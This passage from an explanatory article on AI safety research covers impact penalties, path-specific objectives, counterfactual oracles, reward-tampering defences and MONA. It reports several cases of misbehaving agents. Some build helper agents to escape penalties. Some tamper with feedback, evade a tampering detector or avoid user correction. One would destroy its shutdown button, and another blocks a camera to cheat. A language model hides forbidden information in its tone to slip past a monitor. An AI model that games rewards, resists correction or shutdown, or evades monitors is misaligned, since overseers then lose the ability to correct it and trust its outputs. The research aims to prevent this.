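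In a smaller test with three models, instructing the models to seek confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Other people's choices

People in the gridworlds walk back and forth or wait for their sushi, but real people react to what an agent does. A penalty has to count their reactions either as the agent's effects or as their own. Suppose an agent pushes a vase across a table to within reach of a person, who then decides to break it. Under an inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase. An agent that is penalized for everyone's reactions can lower its penalty by restricting what people can do. Turner calls such an agent *clingy*, because it prevents people's effects as well as its own.

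Turner's remedy was to compare acting with not acting at every step, without counting people's later decisions. But then the agent can cause effects without penalty by using threats or persuasion to get people to produce them. Turner came to doubt that any concise formula could avoid the need to judge which kinds of influence on people are acceptable.

One reply is that an agent penalized for people's reactions might simply avoid influencing people, since restricting them would itself be a large effect. That works only if the penalty counts a loss of freedom as an effect, and nobody has shown how to measure this robustly. The choice of whether to penalize reactions is easier for recommenders in one respect, because agitation is a person's reaction to a post, and a penalty that ignored reactions would miss the harm it was meant to prevent.

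### Helper agents

AUP limits only what the agent itself is able to do, so an agent could get around it by building another agent. Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a robot that earns a reward when any robot first reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which is eight moves away at the start. Under an inaction baseline, the robot is penalized whenever it is fewer than eight moves from the red button, because being closer makes it more able to reach that button. The short corridor to the blue button passes within that distance, and the route that avoids the penalty takes 28 moves.

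The robot can instead stay where it is and assemble a helper, which walks down the short corridor in nine moves. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could get the red button pressed, which has not changed. If each move multiplies the reward by 0.9 and assembly takes five moves, the reward is worth 0.23 with the helper and 0.05 by the long route.

To escape the penalty, the first robot has to give up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the first robot could send it to the red button, which would increase the first robot's own ability. The helper also has to stay off the red button, since pressing it would change the auxiliary reward that the first robot could expect. The stepwise baseline is even weaker, because once the helper exists, the first robot can do nothing forever without penalty while the helper does whatever it is programmed to do. Inaction rollouts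 narrow this gap because the helper cannot distinguish simulated inaction from real inaction, so it ends up with roughly the limits it would have under an inaction baseline.

To count the helper's abilities as well, a designer would need a way to recognise helpers. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could do the helper's job. It makes little sense to measure a boulder's ability to press the red button.

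Turner replied to such worries that simple penalties had already scaled to complex environments. The SafeLife results support that, but the experiments did not test whether an agent would build a helper. The worry matters most for agents that can write and launch other programs, which today's software agents can do far more easily than a robot in a gridworld.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow until they affect everything. If moving a hand eventually rearranges every molecule in the atmosphere, then every action has an enormous impact when measured molecule by molecule. Since the agent will move all the air anyway, a penalty on that measure gives it no reason not to move the air wherever suits its purposes, a problem Arbital calls "chaotic permissiveness".

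Measuring only large-scale features, such as whether a hurricane strikes, does not obviously help. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed* objects that the AI would then use vast amounts of technology to offset its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto the course it would otherwise have taken.

The usual reply is to compare probabilities instead of outcomes. Moving a hand to the left or to the right may decide whether there is a hurricane next year, but nobody can predict which movement would cause it, so the probability of a hurricane is the same after both. The penalty is then close to zero, so the agent has nothing to cancel. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects in SafeLife similarly. They let the game run for 1,000 steps with and without the agent's intervention, and compare how often each kind of cell occupies each place.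 If an agent disturbs a chaotic region that soon grows back, it scores almost the same as if it had left the region alone.

The reply depends on whose probabilities the penalty uses. If an AI could predict the weather well enough to aim a hurricane, aiming it would change the probabilities the AI itself predicts. A penalty based on those predictions would count that change, but one based on a cruder model would not.

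### The missing counterfactual

Both inaction baselines describe a world that did not happen. In a simulator, one can rerun the level without the agent. Outside a simulator, finding the baseline requires counterfactual reasoning and therefore a known causal model, as Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues point out in *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019).

Rahaman and colleagues use no baseline. They train a network to assign each state a number that tends to rise over time when an agent acts at random. Vases break more often than they become whole again, so the number rises when a vase breaks, and rises about a hundred times as much when a hundred break. The agent receives a penalty for each increase. This measure is sensitive to magnitude and needs no causal model, but without a baseline it cannot separate the agent's effects from anyone else's. When a customer eats the sushi, the number should also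 rise, so the agent would again have a reason to take the dish away.

Carey suggests keeping the baseline but comparing distributions that a randomised trial can measure, as with the impact incentive. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the posts, the divergence of 60% agitation from 10% agitation is 1.08 bits.

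### What a penalty makes an agent control

A penalty on a variable makes the agent's utility depend on that variable. Carey observes that this creates an instrumental control incentive, even where none existed. For example, the recommender whose clicks depend only on the post had nothing to gain from users' opinions. With λ = 0.4, it scores highest by showing calm posts, at 0.32. If it showed calm posts but users' opinions were what outrage posts would produce, it would score 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12. The penalty therefore gives it an incentive to keep users' opinions near the baseline.

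How the agent responds to this incentive depends on the baseline. Suppose a news story would raise agitation from 10% to 30% among users who see calm posts, hiding the story would lose the recommender 0.05 clicks per user, and the penalty applies to departures from the baseline in either direction. If the baseline is fixed at 10%, hiding the story avoids a penalty of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the recommender hides it. If the baseline is what users would think after seeing both calm posts and the story, leaving the story in incurs no penalty, while hiding it loses 0.05 clicks and incurs a penalty of 0.08, so the recommender leaves it in.

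Carey argues that designers sometimes want this kind of active control. They may have a clear idea of how a variable should behave and want to prevent any drift, whoever causes it. For example, if political activists are using a platform to draw people into extremism, its owner may want the recommender to counteract them, and a penalty with a fixed baseline gives it an incentive to do so. The same penalty would be a mistake for a variable that people should be free to change themselves. Users discover new interests, and a recommender penalized for every departure from their old ones would have an incentive to keep new topics out of their feeds. If the only concern is that the recommender itself might manipulate people, Carey prefers training that removes its incentive to do so.

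## Objectives that ignore a chosen causal path

A designer who worries only about deliberate manipulation can train the recommender as if its posts could not change anyone's opinion. Each post's score is then the clicks it would get if users held the opinions that a calm post would have left them with. Outrage scores 0.285, the nested counterfactual from earlier, and calm scores 0.32. The recommender therefore shows calm posts, even though outrage would actually get 0.46. The designer doesn't have to decide which opinions are good, or how many clicks a given amount of agitation is worth.

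*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed this idea into a general method for protecting *delicate* variables. A delicate variable is both *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (deliberately influencing it can easily do harm). Political beliefs are subtle because there may be no ethical ranking of them, or it may be wrong for a company to write one down. A share price can be subtle because deliberately influencing it may be illegal market manipulation. The code that computes an agent's reward is subtle because an agent that rewrote it could also remove the penalty for rewriting it.

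The method is safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable. It comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places, but it survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Similarly, making users type a repository's name before they can delete the repository prevents accidental deletions but does not stop an attacker.

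### How the objective works

Let Z be the delicate variables and ā a default action, such as showing a calm post. The *path-specific objective* scores an action a by

E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

which is the expected utility if the agent took action a but Z behaved as it would have under ā. In the posts example, this differs from Pearl's natural direct effect only by a constant, the 0.32 that calm posts earn.

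Training on this objective trains the agent as if the causal graph had no arrows into Z from the agent's actions or from anything they change. No directed path then runs from the decision to Z, so by the graphical criterion, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. When the agent acts repeatedly, the designers also have to assume a policy for its later actions.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate the value that Z would have taken:

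| Baseline | Value given to the delicate variable | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would become under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | What it usually becomes, given its present value | Designers know how it tends to change |
| Fixed value | Its present or starting value | It changes little |

The value must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

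The choice of default also affects which post the recommender chooses. If a share q of users are agitated under the default, calm posts score 0.30 + 0.20q and outrage posts score 0.25 + 0.35q, so outrage posts score higher once q exceeds one third. A default policy that picked posts at random would leave 35% of users agitated, giving outrage posts a score of 0.3725 and calm posts 0.37. The recommender would have no incentive to agitate anyone, but it would still choose outrage posts because of the agitation produced by the default.

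### Influence without the incentive

Suppose the default is calm again, but moderate users click on outrage at a rate of 0.35 instead of 0.25. With opinion held at its calm distribution, outrage scores 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.375. This beats 0.32, so the recommender shows outrage. Agitation rises from 10% to 60%, as it would under a recommender that maximised clicks, but here the rise is a by-product.

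The objective still removes the incentive to agitate people further. Fury posts with the same click rates as outrage posts would also score 0.375, so the recommender would gain nothing by switching to them, whereas one that maximised clicks would.

### Two experiments

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tested the method on an agent that tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into a river. They treated the person's position as delicate and used the fixed-value baseline, so the agent evaluated each plan as if the person would stay where they were. For comparison, they calculated a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging.

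| Agent | Behaviour | Actual return | Path-specific return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes barges by accident, and once the person is in the river, it takes the short path. It will not move the person as a means to an end, but it does respond to where the person is. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty for barging would have worked equally well here. The experiment shows how the method behaves, but it does not show that the method is necessary when the harm is so easy to specify.

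The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the platform, because they thought a recommender could fairly win loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that population-based training uses to decide which recommenders to copy, so that it measured how well each recommender would have done if its users' interests had followed one of the three baselines.

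All three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, without noticeably reducing accuracy or changing loyalty. They added less than 15% to training time. But interests kept drifting, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. The theory predicts this for an unstable variable.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Several earlier designs also ignore a causal path. A *counterfactual oracle* answers questions about the future as if nobody would read its answers. In the design of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

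R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer o stays hidden and 0 if not, F is the outcome, and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is therefore the outcome to expect if nobody reads the forecast. In the bank example, suppose the bank fails 10% of the time when nobody sees a forecast. The oracle answers 10%, which is still correct once people read it, and it has nothing to gain by starting a run.

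In other cases, an answer becomes wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the network correctly predicted that a company would make 6 with the prediction hidden, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. A forecaster trained on published answers could have learned to predict 10.5, which would be correct only because publishing it would raise the profit to 10.5.

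The design also limits what people can ask. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment when the answer is hidden. People cannot ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system plans with.

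### Protecting what an agent learns to want

Some agents learn their reward function from people while they act, which gives them a reason to influence what people tell them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal with the higher reward by asking the mother.

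A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Preventing rigging does not stop an agent from influencing its reward function. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

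Any such process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so provides no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

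In a small gridworld where both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. Until it asked, it valued both careers equally, so it went straight for the banker's money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The counterfactual agent, whose default was to ask the mother, went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The drawback is that people can't freely correct an uninfluenceable process. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a lot in advance.

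*Current-reward optimisation* instead scores all future events by the agent's current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that is meant to collect diamonds but whose reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles changes the reward function directly. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, and collects both.

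If an agent uses its current reward function but foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its later selves would share its present goal, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and then collects diamonds. The designers therefore have to remove both the direct path from the reward function to the reward and the path that runs through the agent's later decisions.

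### Decoupled approval

An agent can also tamper with feedback about its individual actions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues introduced *decoupled approval* in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). In this method, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor about the other. It learns only from the supervisor's answer.

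Suppose the supervisor gives a score of 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent currently does each half the time, tampering raises the scores it receives by 5 on average, whichever action it asks about. It receives an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering, so it learns to work.

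In a simulated 3D world, agents collected apples, and their feedback was stored as the distance between two movable blocks. An agent could therefore raise its score by moving a block.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

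Most of the improvement came from training each action on immediate approval. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks but did not go looking for them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. A penalty based on a trained tampering detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed.

These results depend on a supervisor that could already play well, since the approval came from a network trained on the true reward. The proof also requires tampering to shift every score by the same amount. An agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of one particular action would break this assumption, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds of tampering break it too.

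### An off-switch that the agent ignores

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor formalised Chris Olah's idea of taking the default from the agent's own policy. One action drawn from that policy determines the delicate variable, and a separate action determines everything else. A policy is optimal if it is a best response to the delicate variable it produces.

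In Taylor's example, an AI can shut down, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, its utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, it gets 10 if it simply shut down, 5 if it pressed the button itself, and 0 for the other two actions. The only stable policy is to choose between shutting down and making ten paperclips with equal probability. The AI then has no reason to press or destroy the button, but its real utility is always zero, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down without making paperclips, and people do press it when it makes ten.

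A comment on *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* points out that such an AI also ignores evidence about the button. If it saw people preparing to shut it down, it would not take this as a sign that its goal was wrong, so it would not start limiting the damage.

### MONA and later rewards

MONA, the training method described earlier, ignores the path from an action to later rewards and relies on an overseer's approval instead. Besides the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on loan decisions. A language model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

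Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one example, it described identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. Under MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and the same change had no effect.

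In the test mentioned earlier where approval depended on outcomes, the researchers replaced the approval score with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The model again learned to pass on nationality through its tone, this time to the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to become less safe as approval depends more on outcomes, until it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

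A third experiment used a small gridworld in which a camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall into a hole. An agent that blocks the camera can score with two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the original data for a neural-network version of this experiment. In that data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

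That agent had an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath also tried approval scores from simple trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer, because an agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat. The runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run.

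MONA does not stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Designers can shorten steps so that an overseer can judge each one, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a short step.

### What designers cannot measure

For a single post, the objective requires only the independent-noise assumption used to calculate the 0.285 figure. Scoring several posts is harder. Suppose outrage also makes people visit more often. Extra visits bring more clicks, which the designers want to count, but they also expose people to more posts that change their opinions, which the designers want to ignore. To score outrage, the objective needs the clicks of a hypothetical user who visits as often as outrage would make them, but whose opinions developed as if they had visited only as often as calm posts would make them.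 Nobody can visit at both rates at once, so no experiment can measure this user's clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that path-specific effects lasting more than one step generally have this problem.

Designers can calculate these effects in a simulator and approximate them elsewhere. A poor approximation doesn't necessarily restore the incentive in the diagram, but the agent may still manipulate people through a proxy, as Armstrong and Gorman's game showed. Designers also need a correct causal graph and a way to observe the delicate variable, which is difficult for something like a belief. They also have to decide which variables count as delicate, and a different team might have protected users' loyalty as well as their interests.

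Stability is even harder to establish, because that would mean ruling out harm from every ordinary way of pursuing the goal, and a single harmful by-product would disprove it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. Most of the experiments on feeds found small or undetectable effects, which offers some support, but they lasted only weeks or months.

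The method can also reduce useful performance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that MONA would miss moves like a famous one by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until after the game. Those players' approval would probably not have taught the program to make it.

### When to ignore a path and when to penalise

Ignoring a causal path suits variables that have no agreed right value and that ordinary behaviour seldom harms, especially if people should be free to change them. A recommender whose objective ignores opinion would leave in the news story that the penalised recommender hid to keep agitation at 10%, because hiding it would lose clicks and gain nothing. The code that computes a reward is also a good candidate, because designers can isolate it well enough that an agent is unlikely to alter it by accident.

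A penalty is better than an objective that ignores the causal path when most of the harm comes from side effects and designers can define an acceptable baseline. A robot whose objective ignored the condition of a vase would have no incentive to break it, but would still walk through it whenever that was the shortest route.

Designers can also combine a penalty with an objective that ignores the path through opinion. In the version where moderate users click on outrage at a rate of 0.35, a click-maximising recommender chooses calm only if the penalty on the rise in agitation has a weight above 0.36. If its clicks are scored with opinion held at its calm distribution, a weight above 0.11 is enough, because the penalty no longer has to outweigh the extra clicks from agitation. As with any penalty, though, the designers must be willing to have the recommender act to keep opinion at the baseline.
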